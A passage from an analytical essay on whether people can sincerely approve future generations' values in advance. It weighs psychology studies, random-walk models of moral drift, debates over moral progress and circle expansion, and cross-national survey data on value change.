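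He finds the same narrowness among people who study the future professionally. When they study climate change or dangerous AI, he writes, they often foresee enormous technological change but assume that human values will stay almost fixed. He calls this an impoverished imagination about values, and he leaves open whether correcting it would make people gloomier. Someone who considered a wider range of possible values might discover that good futures are more varied than they had supposed, or that they are rarer.

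Yudkowsky's experiment in *Eutopia is Scary* shows how hard it is to escape one's own preferences, even on purpose. He tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place, adding any arguably good idea that offended him. For example, he loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so he got rid of textbooks and made discussing science in public as rude as giving away the end of a film. The result attracted him so strongly that he began to wonder whether textbooks really did take the fun out of science. But he had included only ideas that he considered arguably good and had deliberately avoided making the future worse, so the exercise produced values that were strange to him but none that he would have wanted to fight.

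### What people expect of others and of themselves

Psychologists have not directly tested selective openness about the values of distant generations, but some experiments are relevant to why mild changes come to mind so easily.

Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked people what they thought, what they believed others thought now, and what they believed others would think later. In six studies covering politics, scientific beliefs, entertainment and consumer products, participants tended to expect others to move towards the participants' own views. This tendency was stronger than the habit of overestimating how many people already agree with oneself. It appeared in several cultures, was distinct from general optimism, and was strongest when people regarded their view as objective fact rather than taste.

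If a supporter and an opponent of the same policy both expect the public to come round to their view, at least one of them is mistaken. A person who expects descendants to agree with them can also promise to accept those descendants' values while expecting to give up almost nothing, which would help to explain how pre-approval can be sincere. But this only partly matches Alexander's charge. He describes people who expect the future to be somewhat *more* progressive than they are, while Rogers and colleagues found that people expect opinion to converge on the view they already hold. The two fit together if progressives think of themselves as ahead of the public and of the future as a continuation of the same movement, but the studies did not examine this. Nor did they ask whether participants would approve of a future that had moved the other way. A forecast about public opinion on a president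 or a brand of phone is also quite different from a forecast about slavery in 2500.

People also seem to underestimate how much they themselves will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. In the study of values, some 2,700 adults rated the importance of ideals such as security and success. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the reports of people ten years older, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. In a smaller study about money, participants would pay an average of $129 to hear their current favourite band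 play in ten years, but only $80 to hear their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

One of the critics' two main complaints about the method is that people may exaggerate how different they used to be, so the gap would come from faulty memory rather than faulty prediction. For personality, the researchers could check the reports against a separate survey that had followed the same people for about a decade. The reports held up reasonably well, but there was no comparable check for values.

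The other complaint is statistical. Suppose a man rates security at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. He knows that his rating will move by one point over the next decade, but not whether it will rise or fall. Asked to predict his future rating, he gives his best guess, 5, the midpoint between 4 and 6. Ten years later he accurately reports a change of one point. A researcher who compares the predicted change of zero with the reported change of one will attribute an illusion to him, although he never believed that he would stay the same. Asking people how much they expect to change, but not in which direction, avoids this problem.

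The finding also covers only changes within an adult's life over ten years. Values can change between generations even if no individual changes, because older people die and younger people grow up with different ideas. If people do underestimate how much they change over a decade, they may be no better at imagining how other people's values will change over several centuries, but this is an extrapolation. The study is evidence against assuming that one's present values are final, but it does not show whether later values will be better or worse.

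### Anger at the question

Alexander also charges that people become angry when someone raises a really bad case. The most relevant evidence is in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), which reports five experiments on thoughts that people regard as forbidden.

In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a large sum of money. They condemned him for choosing the money, but they also thought less of an administrator who chose the child after deliberating for a long time, as if merely considering the exchange were an offence. In other experiments, people with strongly egalitarian views about race were the angriest at anyone who used racial statistics to set insurance premiums, even when the statistics were relevant to the risk. In the last experiment, Christian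 fundamentalists considered alternative versions of Bible stories, such as one in which Jesus had a different personality because Joseph had left Mary. They were the most likely to reject such possibilities and, after merely contemplating them, to want to reaffirm their faith.

The experiments show that hypothetical questions can make people measurably angry, even at someone who reaches the approved answer. The anger is not limited to progressives, whom Alexander had mainly in mind. But the experiments dealt with present trade-offs, present statistics and the sacred past, not future values, and their participants had not first claimed to be open to everything. To show selective openness, an experiment would need to find people who make that claim and then refuse to discuss the cases that would test it.

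Philosophers have studied a related reluctance in readers of fiction. David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that readers easily tolerate outdated factual beliefs in old books but find it hard to enter into moral sentiments they reject. Later philosophers called this imaginative resistance. In a standard example, the narrator of a story says that a mother was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers can imagine that she killed the baby and that her neighbours approved. Many resist imagining that the killing was right, even in the story, though they accept talking wolves and faster-than-light travel.

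Tamar Gendler argued in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000) that the obstacle is mostly unwillingness. In her view, readers suspect that the author wants them to apply the story's moral judgement to the real world, and they decline. Other philosophers think that readers cannot imagine the judgement being true, because the facts described in the story determine whether the act was wrong, and the author cannot change that by saying otherwise. Danaher notes that both the nature and the limits of the phenomenon are disputed.

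Both explanations could help account for how readers treated Yudkowsky's premise. Asked to picture a good society that permitted rape, they changed the meaning of "rape" until the society could be good. But imaginative resistance does not excuse someone from considering bad futures. People taking the graded test only have to imagine people who believe slavery is right, as readers of history often do. They don't have to imagine that it is right. Danaher points out that a historian of science can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, without believing in it. He thinks people can explore unfamiliar moral outlooks in the same way. The resistance arises when a person tries to endorse those outlooks, which anyone who promises to endorse all future values has committed to doing.

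### Plausibility and moral seriousness

A defender of pre-approval might object that the test is unfair. People who say they will eat anything usually mean any ordinary food. Similarly, "any future values" might mean only those that could really come about, and a stadium full of torturers might seem too unlikely to count.

Hopster's *Future value change* (2022) gives the best available account of which value changes should count as realistic possibilities. A realistic possibility must be compatible with what people know and have some positive evidence in its favour. That evidence may be a well-understood mechanism that could bring the change about, or a precedent, because what has happened before might, other things being equal, happen again. Hopster agrees with Danaher that forecasters should ignore a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knee. Known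 facts don't rule that world out, but there is no positive evidence for it.

He relies on history more than Danaher does, and doubts that any fixed list of goods can cover everything people might come to value. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and he does not think it reduces to anything on Danaher's list. Values can also fade. Illegitimate birth was a serious moral matter in England until the early twentieth century but has since lost almost all its moral significance.

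Hopster's standard is sensible for forecasters, but it doesn't help the defender, because it rules out a future of knee-scratchers but not one of slaveholders. Slavery existed in a great many societies for most of recorded history. Yudkowsky mentions that setting a cat on fire was popular entertainment in the sixteenth century, and Roman crowds watched people die in arenas. Even the detail in his novella has a partial precedent, since English law did not fully recognise rape within marriage until 1991. If precedent makes a future realistic, the worst cases in the test are more realistic than the abolition of privacy, which no large society has tried.

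Hopster would give such cases extra attention. He draws on climate science, where researchers have criticised a habit of concentrating on the most likely outcomes. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the ocean circulation that includes the Gulf Stream was highly unlikely to collapse this century. Hopster thinks a collapse is probably still a realistic possibility, and it would do immense harm. Because changes in values are even harder to predict, he advises people making practical decisions to start with the changes that would be most harmful, ask which of them are realistic, and prepare for those. With selective openness, people instead start with changes they would like and never get to the others.

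The other defence is that some things ought not to be open questions. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the British moral philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that she did not want to argue with anyone who thought it an open question whether to have an innocent person judicially executed, because such a person "shows a corrupt mind". On this view, the participants had reason to distrust the slow administrator, since a decent man doesn't need an afternoon to decide whether a child is worth more than the budget. Nor does a decent reader need to weigh up the merits of a society that has legalised rape. A playful thought experiment can also hurt people who have suffered what it describes, in a way that its inventor never has to feel.

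This view has considerable merit. It gives authors a reason to choose their examples carefully, since slavery or public torture will test pre-approval just as well as rape does. It also describes a kind of moral reliability that people want in their friends. But Anscombe was talking about what a person should treat as an option, and people can ask whether future generations might restore slavery without treating it as one. People who refuse even to think about that possibility will be badly placed to prevent it. Abolitionists had to describe slavery in detail to fight it.

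More importantly, someone who refuses on these grounds has already answered the question. They reject slavery so firmly that they won't discuss accepting it, no matter who comes to favour it or when. That position is respectable, and Alexander, who asks whether people may defend their own values even if those values are provincial, would not object to it. But it is incompatible with welcoming whatever values come next.

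A person can therefore reasonably limit advance approval to future values that stay within certain moral limits, or to those that differ from present ones only in ways they have thought about. But someone who approves of "any future values except the ones I would find monstrous" is relying on their present idea of what is monstrous, which is among the things they had promised to leave open to revision.

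## Whether the historical record shows moral progress

Much of the appeal of pre-approval comes from the apparent moral progress of the past, from ancient empires that lived on slave labour to present democracies. But history would look nearly the same if values had wandered at random. People judge each earlier society by how far its values are from their own, and any path, even a random one, gets closer to its endpoint.

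Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this point in a comment on *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends the idea of moral progress. Kokotajlo attached a graph, which he credited to Nico Mace, of several random walks, paths in which every step goes in a random direction. The graph plots each walk's distance from its position at step 10,000. Every line has to reach zero at that step, although nothing pulls the walks towards those positions.

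### A random walk towards the present

Suppose that *n* numbers describe a society's values, one for how much it prizes obedience, another for how much it prizes equality, and so on. In each generation, every number moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has variance *s*². The moves are independent of one another. Over *t* generations the moves in any one number tend to cancel, but their variances add up, so the expected squared change in that number is *s*²*t*. Adding the squared changes for all *n* numbers gives the expected squared distance from today's values:

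E[distance²] = *n* · *s*² · *t*.

The formula is the same whether *t* counts generations back or forward. With *n* = 100, *s* = 1 and 25 years to a generation, the typical distance is √(100 × 100) = 100 for a society a hundred generations ago, roughly the time of classical Athens. It falls to 50 for one twenty-five generations ago, around 1400, and to 0 now, then rises to 50 again for one twenty-five generations ahead.

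Someone who scores societies by their closeness to the present would therefore see 2,500 years of improvement. The improvement would look steady and would seem to speed up, since the distance falls by 50 over the first seventy-five generations and by another 50 over the last twenty-five. With only one value to track, the society of fifty generations ago would have about a 35 per cent chance of being closer to the present than the society of twenty-five generations ago, and people would notice such reversals. With a hundred values, the chance is below one in ten thousand.

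After today, the distance from our values grows again, so the future looks like decline to people living now. People twenty-five generations ahead will look back and see history leading up to their own values.

In a random walk, the direction of past changes in values also can't be extrapolated. Suppose one line runs from a past society's values to today's, and another from today's values to a future society's. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite ways and 0 if they are at right angles. Past and future moves are uncorrelated, so the cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, or 0.1 in this example. If society had become more equal and less religious over the last twenty-five generations, nobody could infer that either change would continue.

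Kokotajlo claims that people have no good reason yet to think that whatever drives changes in values is reliably good, though he does not believe that values really change at random. The random walk undermines one reason they might have offered, which is that the past seems to improve towards the present. It would seem to do so whether values had truly been improving or only wandering. An observation that is equally likely either way should not change a person's opinion, so someone who thought progress 70 per cent likely on other grounds should still think so. The argument therefore does not show that there was no progress.

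It also assumes that people see the past as inferior, and often they don't. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants believed that morality had declined over the previous hundred years. They were rating how strongly people endorse moral values and how well they live up to them, which is different from comparing laws on slavery or marriage. A man can believe that his great-grandparents were more honest than his neighbours but badly wrong about race. The belief in decline may rest partly on a flattering picture of the past. It weakened after participants talked with an AI system, because they lowered their ratings of people a century ago and hardly changed their ratings of people today.

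Old texts partly fit the model. *ProgressGym* (2024) trained a series of language models on writing from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and compared the values they expressed. On questions of world view, language models from distant centuries mostly differed more than those from neighbouring ones, as we would expect from either a random walk or steady progress. On the foundations of morality, such as concern about harm, all the centuries stayed much alike. The comparison covers only people whose writing survived. But if it is roughly right, some values have hardly drifted at all, and a model in which every value drifts at the same speed is too simple.

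### Judging changes one at a time

Readers of an earlier essay by Karnofsky had complained that it is circular to call the acceptance of homosexuality progress, since this judges the past by today's standards. He answers that by "moral progress" he means changes that a reader considers improvements, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning or for some other good reason, and not just whatever changes come next. He doesn't think this requires objective moral truth, and compares it to taste in art, which he considers subjective even though he finds it meaningful to speak of great art. When Kokotajlo raised the random walk, Karnofsky replied that he had never claimed that present society is morally better overall. The acceptance of homosexuality would still be an improvement even if society were worse in many ways.

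This reply works because the random walk only undermines judgements based on overall closeness to the present. Someone who thinks the law was right to stop punishing sex between men can point out that the change spared them prison and that what they did harmed nobody. Both reasons would hold even if the change had come in 1400 and later generations had reversed it. People can still dispute whose standards determine which reasons are good, but that dispute arises for every moral judgement, not just those about history.

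However, the reply does little to support approving values in advance, because judging changes on their merits requires knowing what they are. Kokotajlo added that a process can produce a good change in one situation and a bad one in another. For example, if people tend to adopt moral ideas that sound kind, they will adopt some that are kind, but they may later adopt others that only sound kind.

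### Changes with and without a direction

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks that values have progressed in some areas and wandered in others. In the cases he considers the clearest progress, people who were treated badly are now treated better. Slavery, racism and ethnic conflict have declined, and poor people have more effective rights. He argues that people in almost any period could recognise these changes as benefits to those concerned. If a slave would be better off free, and freeing him would not harm society, nearly everyone in history would have agreed that he should be free. Defenders of slavery had to claim either that some people were better off as slaves, which was usually a factual error, or that others gained enough from slavery to justify it.

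Armstrong contrasts these cases with values that have no obvious direction. People in the past would be horrified that their descendants rarely see their second cousins and gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours. They might concede that courts are fairer and more efficient than private vengeance, but still ask why everyone had become so meek about defending their honour. He adds pairs of opposed virtues, such as spontaneity and responsibility, pride and humility, or honesty and tact. Different cultures balance these differently, and he sees no reason to think the balance is improving rather than just shifting.

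If he is right, the future will contain more of both. As knowledge and wealth grow, people will find more ways to benefit one another, which present people could welcome. The values without a direction will keep moving away from present ones, which is a loss from a present point of view. A person could then approve of the first change in advance without approving of the second.

The division depends on the claim that the end of slavery was mainly a correction of mistakes. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on philosophy, disputed that claim. If moral anti-realism is true, so that no moral claims hold independently of what people value, then loyalty to an extended family can be a terminal value. Dai argued that, by the same reasoning, slavery and racism expressed terminal values too. Slave owners gave their own welfare more weight than that of their slaves, and racists gave more weight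 to their own race. It is hard to see why putting one's family first should count as a terminal value while putting one's race first counts as an error.

Armstrong replied that he had meant something more general, the belief that it is good for families to stick together. People who hold it usually want it for other families too, and he saw no parallel in slavery. He conceded that racism could be a terminal value, which slave owners might develop to justify something they had first valued only as a means. Dai answered with speeches from the eve of the American Civil War. One speaker, Harris, said Mississippi would rather see all its white people burn on a funeral pyre than live as the political and social equals of black people. Another, John Townsend, told white men who owned no slaves that slavery gave even the poorest of them a kind of nobility. These men were defending a social order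 that they valued for its own sake.

Other readers doubted that Armstrong's question about the slave would have won such wide agreement. An owner always loses the slave's labour when a slave is freed, and many people believed that God had assigned everyone a place. A hymn of 1848 still described God as making the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate.

Dai's objection is persuasive about what slaveholders valued, and it means that abolition cannot have been only a matter of learning facts. But part of Armstrong's division still holds. Freed slaves, the people most affected by the change, can usually confirm that they benefited, while nobody can confirm a benefit in the same way when a culture comes to prefer tact to honesty. Whether the slave's gain outweighs the owner's loss is a moral question, and people who answer it as abolitionists did can see a direction in the history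 of abolition that they cannot find in the history of manners.

### Groups that lost moral standing

The most familiar account of the direction of moral change is that people have extended moral concern to more and more beings. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this the expanding circle. His book of that name opens with a passage by the historian W. E. H. Lecky, in which benevolence extends first to the family, then to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Some vegetarians argue from this trend that people should give up meat now, before later generations condemn them for eating it.

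Gwern Branwen's *The Narrowing Circle* replies that the trend depends on leaving out every group that lost its standing. The largest omission is the gods. Ancient Greek cities consulted oracles on affairs of state. When a messenger reported that he had met the god Pan, who complained of neglect, the legislature listened respectfully and remedied the neglect. Builders in Iceland today may hear objections on behalf of elves, but they build anyway.

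The dead have lost standing too, as have some animals. Many societies made offerings to their ancestors and tended their graves, and rich people could endow perpetual prayers for their own souls. Modern courts often refuse to enforce perpetual bequests, few people can name their great-grandparents, and Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies for paint. Some animals were once sacred, and medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them.

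Other groups have gained and lost protection repeatedly. Early Roman law required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn. Imperial Rome later seems to have banned infanticide, with little effect, and Christians condemned it. Attitudes to abortion have moved from acceptance to prohibition and back. Parts of northern Europe had little judicial torture before Roman rule, a lot under it, less afterwards, and more again when states revived Roman law. Branwen thinks these histories look more like cycles or a random walk than an expanding circle.

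One reply is that people stopped honouring the gods because they stopped believing in them, which is a change in factual belief and not in moral concern. Branwen anticipates this by citing C. S. Lewis, who wrote that people no longer execute witches because they no longer believe that witches exist, and that a man who sets no mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice is not being humane. A defender of the expanding circle who uses this reply to discount the loss of the gods must also stop counting the end of witch trials as a gain.

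Some of the losses remain even under that rule, because prisoners and farm animals do exist. *The Narrowing Circle* cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and a report that at least 50,000 men are in solitary confinement every day. Branwen doubts that this is much better than a fixed number of lashes. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, notes that factory farms did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 they were killing over 70 billion land animals a year. The case of the dead is mixed, because disbelief in an afterlife explains why people stopped leaving food at tombs, but not why they should feel free to ignore what someone asked for in a will.

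The size of the circle is also a poor measure of progress. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* points out that people can extend concern too far, to things that have no welfare or interests, so giving less weight to sacred objects may have been an improvement even though it made the circle smaller. The essay adds that few societies treated women as having no moral standing at all. Much of what people call expansion gave more weight to the interests of those already inside the circle. Counting who is inside therefore cannot settle whether values have improved, and Branwen's examples, like Karnofsky's, have to be judged one at a time.

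### Tests for a direction

Whether values have moved in a consistent direction is at least partly a factual question. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel outlines how historians might test it. He imagines twenty-six values, each of which a culture can hold to a degree between −1 and +1. Under what he calls the Random Walk Theory, cultures' values shift in no particular direction, and people endorse whatever values they end up with. Under the Arc of History Theory, cultures move slowly and unevenly towards the best set of values.

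The theories predict different patterns in the historical record. Suppose the right degree of racial egalitarianism is +0.8. If history has an arc, cultures that start near +0.8 should stay close to it or soon return, and a culture that starts at −0.6 should approach it over the centuries, with setbacks. Schwitzgebel calls values that attract and hold cultures in this way "magnetic". If values only wander, no position should be hard to leave, and trends in one culture should not match trends in others. He proposes surveying many cultures over several centuries or millennia to look for magnetism and direction, but admits that this would be difficult to do well.

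Distances can grow forever in the random walk above, but his limits on each value prevent this. If every value wanders between −1 and +1 for long enough, distances will level off at about √(26 × 2/3), or 4.2, which is how far apart two unrelated societies would typically be. The recent past would still seem to approach the present, but a society of five thousand years ago would look no worse than one of four thousand years ago.

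Evidence that values have moved in a particular direction would refute the Random Walk Theory, but it would not show that the direction was good. A survey that ended in 1700, for example, might have found slavery magnetic. The evidence is also harder to interpret because cultures influence one another. According to Forethought, many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, so their abolitions do not count as independent discoveries that slavery was wrong.

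Nobody has carried out Schwitzgebel's survey, but Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) have tested part of the idea over a much shorter period. *Global directions of change in moral norms* used international opinion surveys that began in the 1980s to estimate how views on 33 moral issues had changed in 94 societies. The researchers randomly split the societies into two halves 300 times and compared how fast each opinion had gained or lost support in each half. The correlation between the halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. On the 25 issues with enough data, changes in the earlier part of the period also correlated with changes in the later part, at 0.66.

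If opinion in each society had drifted independently, these correlations would have averaged about zero. So the study is good evidence that opinion in many countries has recently moved in common directions. Support for homosexuality rose fastest. The odds that a person would call it justifiable (the number who did divided by the number who did not) almost doubled each decade.

But the study covers only about forty years, and Schwitzgebel allows that a random walk might produce a trend that lasts decades or even centuries. Some changes also went against what a liberal would hope for. Support for equal rights for immigrants fell, an exception to the researchers' theory that opinions spread when people can defend them by appeal to harm, fairness or liberty. In the 35 countries with data, the odds that a person would say parents can be justified in beating their children rose by about 15 per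 cent a decade.

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about ordinary behaviour in places such as offices and parks, and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. People had become more tolerant in general but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Anyone who had extrapolated the general trend to all behaviour would have been wrong about that behaviour within twenty years.

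Written records go back further than surveys. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) used which words appeared near each other in historical texts to estimate how writers felt about particular subjects. Sentiment towards democracy became more positive, while sentiment towards slavery worsened and seems to have dropped around the 1860s, at the time of the American Civil War. This suggests that the method can detect real changes. But people already cite slavery and democracy as examples of moral progress, so these trends are weak evidence about values in general.

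### Whether countries are converging

If people everywhere were learning the same moral truths, we might expect their values to become more alike, and there is some evidence that they have. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis by Santos and colleagues in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study in which more educated people around the world tended to hold values closer to Western ones. This could be because education helps people see what is right, or because schools pass on the values of the countries that developed their curriculum.

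The psychologists Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found that national values had moved apart. They analysed World Values Survey answers given by 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions about values, they calculated the average answer in each country and how widely these averages varied. Differences between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. They increased by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Across all 40 questions the increase was 28 per cent, according to *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm 2026), a review of the evidence for and against convergence.

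Jackson and Medvedev found the same growing differences when they looked only at countries that had taken part in the survey repeatedly, which suggests that the increase wasn't just a result of adding countries over the years. The increase was largest in the early decades and later slowed. Most of the increase came from a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world on tolerance and personal freedom, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

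These results are compatible with the common directions that Strimling and colleagues found, because countries can move the same way at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and about 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. If Hong Kong is on the same path as Canada but some decades behind, the gap will eventually close.

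Other cases don't fit that explanation. Over the course of the survey, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia but rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Talhelm adds an example from inside China, where income per person grew from about $100 to about $10,000 between 1982 and 2020. Provinces with a history of rice farming tend to be more collectivist than wheat-growing provinces, on measures such as how common three-generation households are. The correlation between rice farming and collectivism rose from 0.18 to 0.38, whereas the difference should have shrunk if prosperity made cultures alike. China has only about thirty provinces, so a rise of this size could be chance, but there is no sign of convergence. Talhelm acknowledges strong evidence of convergence elsewhere, since modernisation has lowered birth rates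 and raised divorce rates in very different cultures.

Divergence doesn't show that values are changing at random, because one group of countries might be right and the others slow to follow. Convergence wouldn't show that values are improving, either. But divergence does make it harder to say which values a person would be approving in advance, because the descendants of Australians and of Pakistanis may disagree with each other more than their ancestors did.

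### Whether present agreement will last

Defenders of moral progress can point out that people with very different outlooks already agree on a lot. Nearly everyone wants health, prosperity and some control over their own life, and many political disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects. Forethought accepts all this and agrees that prevailing views on slavery, women and democracy have improved. But it does not accept that most people with power will therefore come to share an accurate view of what is good and act on it.

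One reason is that the goods people agree on are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different terminal values can agree as long as those goods are scarce. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, and another thinks that getting what one wants does. Both will pay for hospitals, because illness causes pain and also frustrates people's plans. But if disease and poverty were gone and technology could shape lives very precisely, the first person may want to create something like uniform bliss, in which people hardly have any wants left to satisfy. The second might see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

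People also have practical reasons to conform. Those who express very unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. The Mormon Church had defended polygamy as a religious practice, but in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation that the practice should end. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their agreement with other Americans is sincere, but it began with government pressure and might not have arisen otherwise.

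Forethought adds that people have done little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. In the random-walk model, if two cultures shared the same values today and then drifted independently, the expected squared distance between them would be 2*ns*²*t*, where *n* is the number of values, *s* is the step size and *t* is the number of generations. With a hundred values and steps of size 1, they would typically be about 71 apart after twenty-five generations, further from each other than either would be from today's values. Careful reflection is not a random walk, and Forethought expects better information to remove some disagreements. But people who start from different moral views and trust different ways of reflecting may move further apart without making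 any mistake.

Forethought argues that past progress does not fill this gap, partly because the world may have converged on liberal values for reasons unrelated to whether those values are right. They may have spread because particular countries won wars, because they suited industrial economies, or because trade rewarded conformity. None of these would guarantee further progress, and the economic reason would no longer apply if AI made human labour worthless.

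Even if past moral progress was real and had a reliable cause, it may not extend to those who cannot speak for themselves. Groups that suffered discrimination and cruelty often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which may explain much of the improvement that Armstrong describes. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot do any of these things. People who might exist in the future cannot complain about decisions that affect whether they will ever live. Forethought also imagines digital minds designed never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude, though that servitude might still be wrong.

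## What causes values to change

Whether past improvements in values will continue depends on what caused them. If people have been gradually discovering moral truths, later values should usually be better than earlier ones, which would give some support to approving future values in advance. If values improved because people became wealthier, the improvements could reverse if people became poorer.

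### Moral insight

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives the account most favourable to pre-approval. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that the world has become more liberal because liberal values are correct. He defines liberalism broadly, as a commitment to moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Huemer is a moral realist, which means he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

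Huemer's evidence is the breadth of the change. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery is now illegal in every country. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer doesn't think a random walk or a series of local causes could explain this. The American Civil War may explain why slaves in the United States became free, but not why every other country also abolished slavery, or why women gained the vote and people stopped seeing conquest as glorious over the same few centuries. The changes fit together as a single outlook, have gone in one direction for a long time, and have affected nearly every society.

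Moral truths can't cause events directly, so Huemer has to explain how they could affect history. He assumes that reason can grasp some of them, much as it grasps mathematics, but that emotion, culture and evolved biases usually interfere. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice an error. They seldom move far from their own culture's views. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century against religious persecution, but he would not tolerate atheists because he thought oaths could not bind them. Huemer expects reformers like Locke to prevail because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions. The next generation starts from the improved norms, and a few of its members go a little further. A society can improve a great deal in this way even if almost everyone believes what they were taught.

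On this account further progress is likely, and Huemer expects it. But he defends a tendency over centuries, which is compatible with many bad changes along the way. His mechanism also depends on influential people being less biased than others, and they have not always been. Professors, doctors and progressive politicians, many of whom saw themselves as reformers, supported the compulsory sterilisation laws of the early twentieth century.

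Critics have replied with a debunking argument, one that explains why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that dominant males ruled early human bands, as they do among chimpanzees. Roughly 200,000 years ago, foragers overthrew these males and enforced equality, at least among adult men. Farming brought hierarchy back, and militaristic farming societies exterminated or absorbed their egalitarian neighbours. But most people still disliked being abused for their rulers' benefit and resisted when they could. Their resistance took a long time to succeed because kings had armies. As societies became less violent, people grew less used to violence and more easily upset by it, which encouraged further reform.

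If this is right, modern liberalism is partly a return to something older, and self-interest and empathy brought it about. Cofnas argues that we can explain both motives without appealing to moral truth, since natural selection would have produced them anyway. He claims only to have shown that anti-realists can explain the same history, not to have refuted moral realism. His account also explains the coherence that Huemer points out. Slaves, women and colonised peoples all wanted others to stop dominating them, so their demands fit together as one outlook.

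The two accounts differ more about the future. If self-interest drives liberalisation, it should continue where ordinary people have some power over their rulers, but it could stop or reverse if rulers no longer needed their subjects' labour or consent. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) also argues that the record fits moral anti-realism better than realism. According to Cofnas, Hopster holds that trade, shared experiences such as the world wars, and pressure to conform have drawn societies into a common culture, and that this culture is liberal partly by accident. The same pressure to conform could presumably spread other values if a different culture became dominant.

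### Argument

People might also change their values because they hear arguments, whether or not the arguments are sound. Strimling and colleagues found common trends in survey data from many countries, which they explain with what they call moral argument theory. They assume that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade conservatives but not liberals. Supporters of gay marriage can appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents usually appeal to purity and authority, so the supporters' arguments can persuade more people.

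Their model has a population in which a fraction *q* are liberals and the rest are conservatives. Call the opinion with the better case in terms of harm, fairness and liberty the favoured opinion. It has the support of a share *l* of the liberals and a share *c* of the conservatives, and so of a share *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* of everyone. In each period, a person has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If they disagree with that opinion, they switch to it with probability *s*. The exception is a liberal who already holds the favoured opinion, who gives it up with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* measures how much better its case is. In one period, the shares change by

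Δ*l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

Δ*c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*).

If half of each group holds the favoured opinion at the start, support among liberals immediately rises by *ads*/4 and support among conservatives doesn't change. But once more liberals hold the opinion, conservatives hear it defended more often than attacked and begin to adopt it. Eventually almost everyone holds it. The change is faster when the opinion has a better case and when there are more liberals.

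To test this, Strimling and colleagues asked people in Greece and the United States which arguments support each side of 33 issues. Opinions with better arguments based on harm, fairness and liberty had tended to gain support around the world, and the effect was stronger in societies whose members rely more on such arguments. The group had earlier found that the theory closely fitted 44 years of American polling.

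In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the main assumption directly. They asked 375 Americans for their views on nine issues, including military spending and same-sex marriage, and then gave them short arguments to read. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while those about loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives. Earlier similar experiments had given mixed results.

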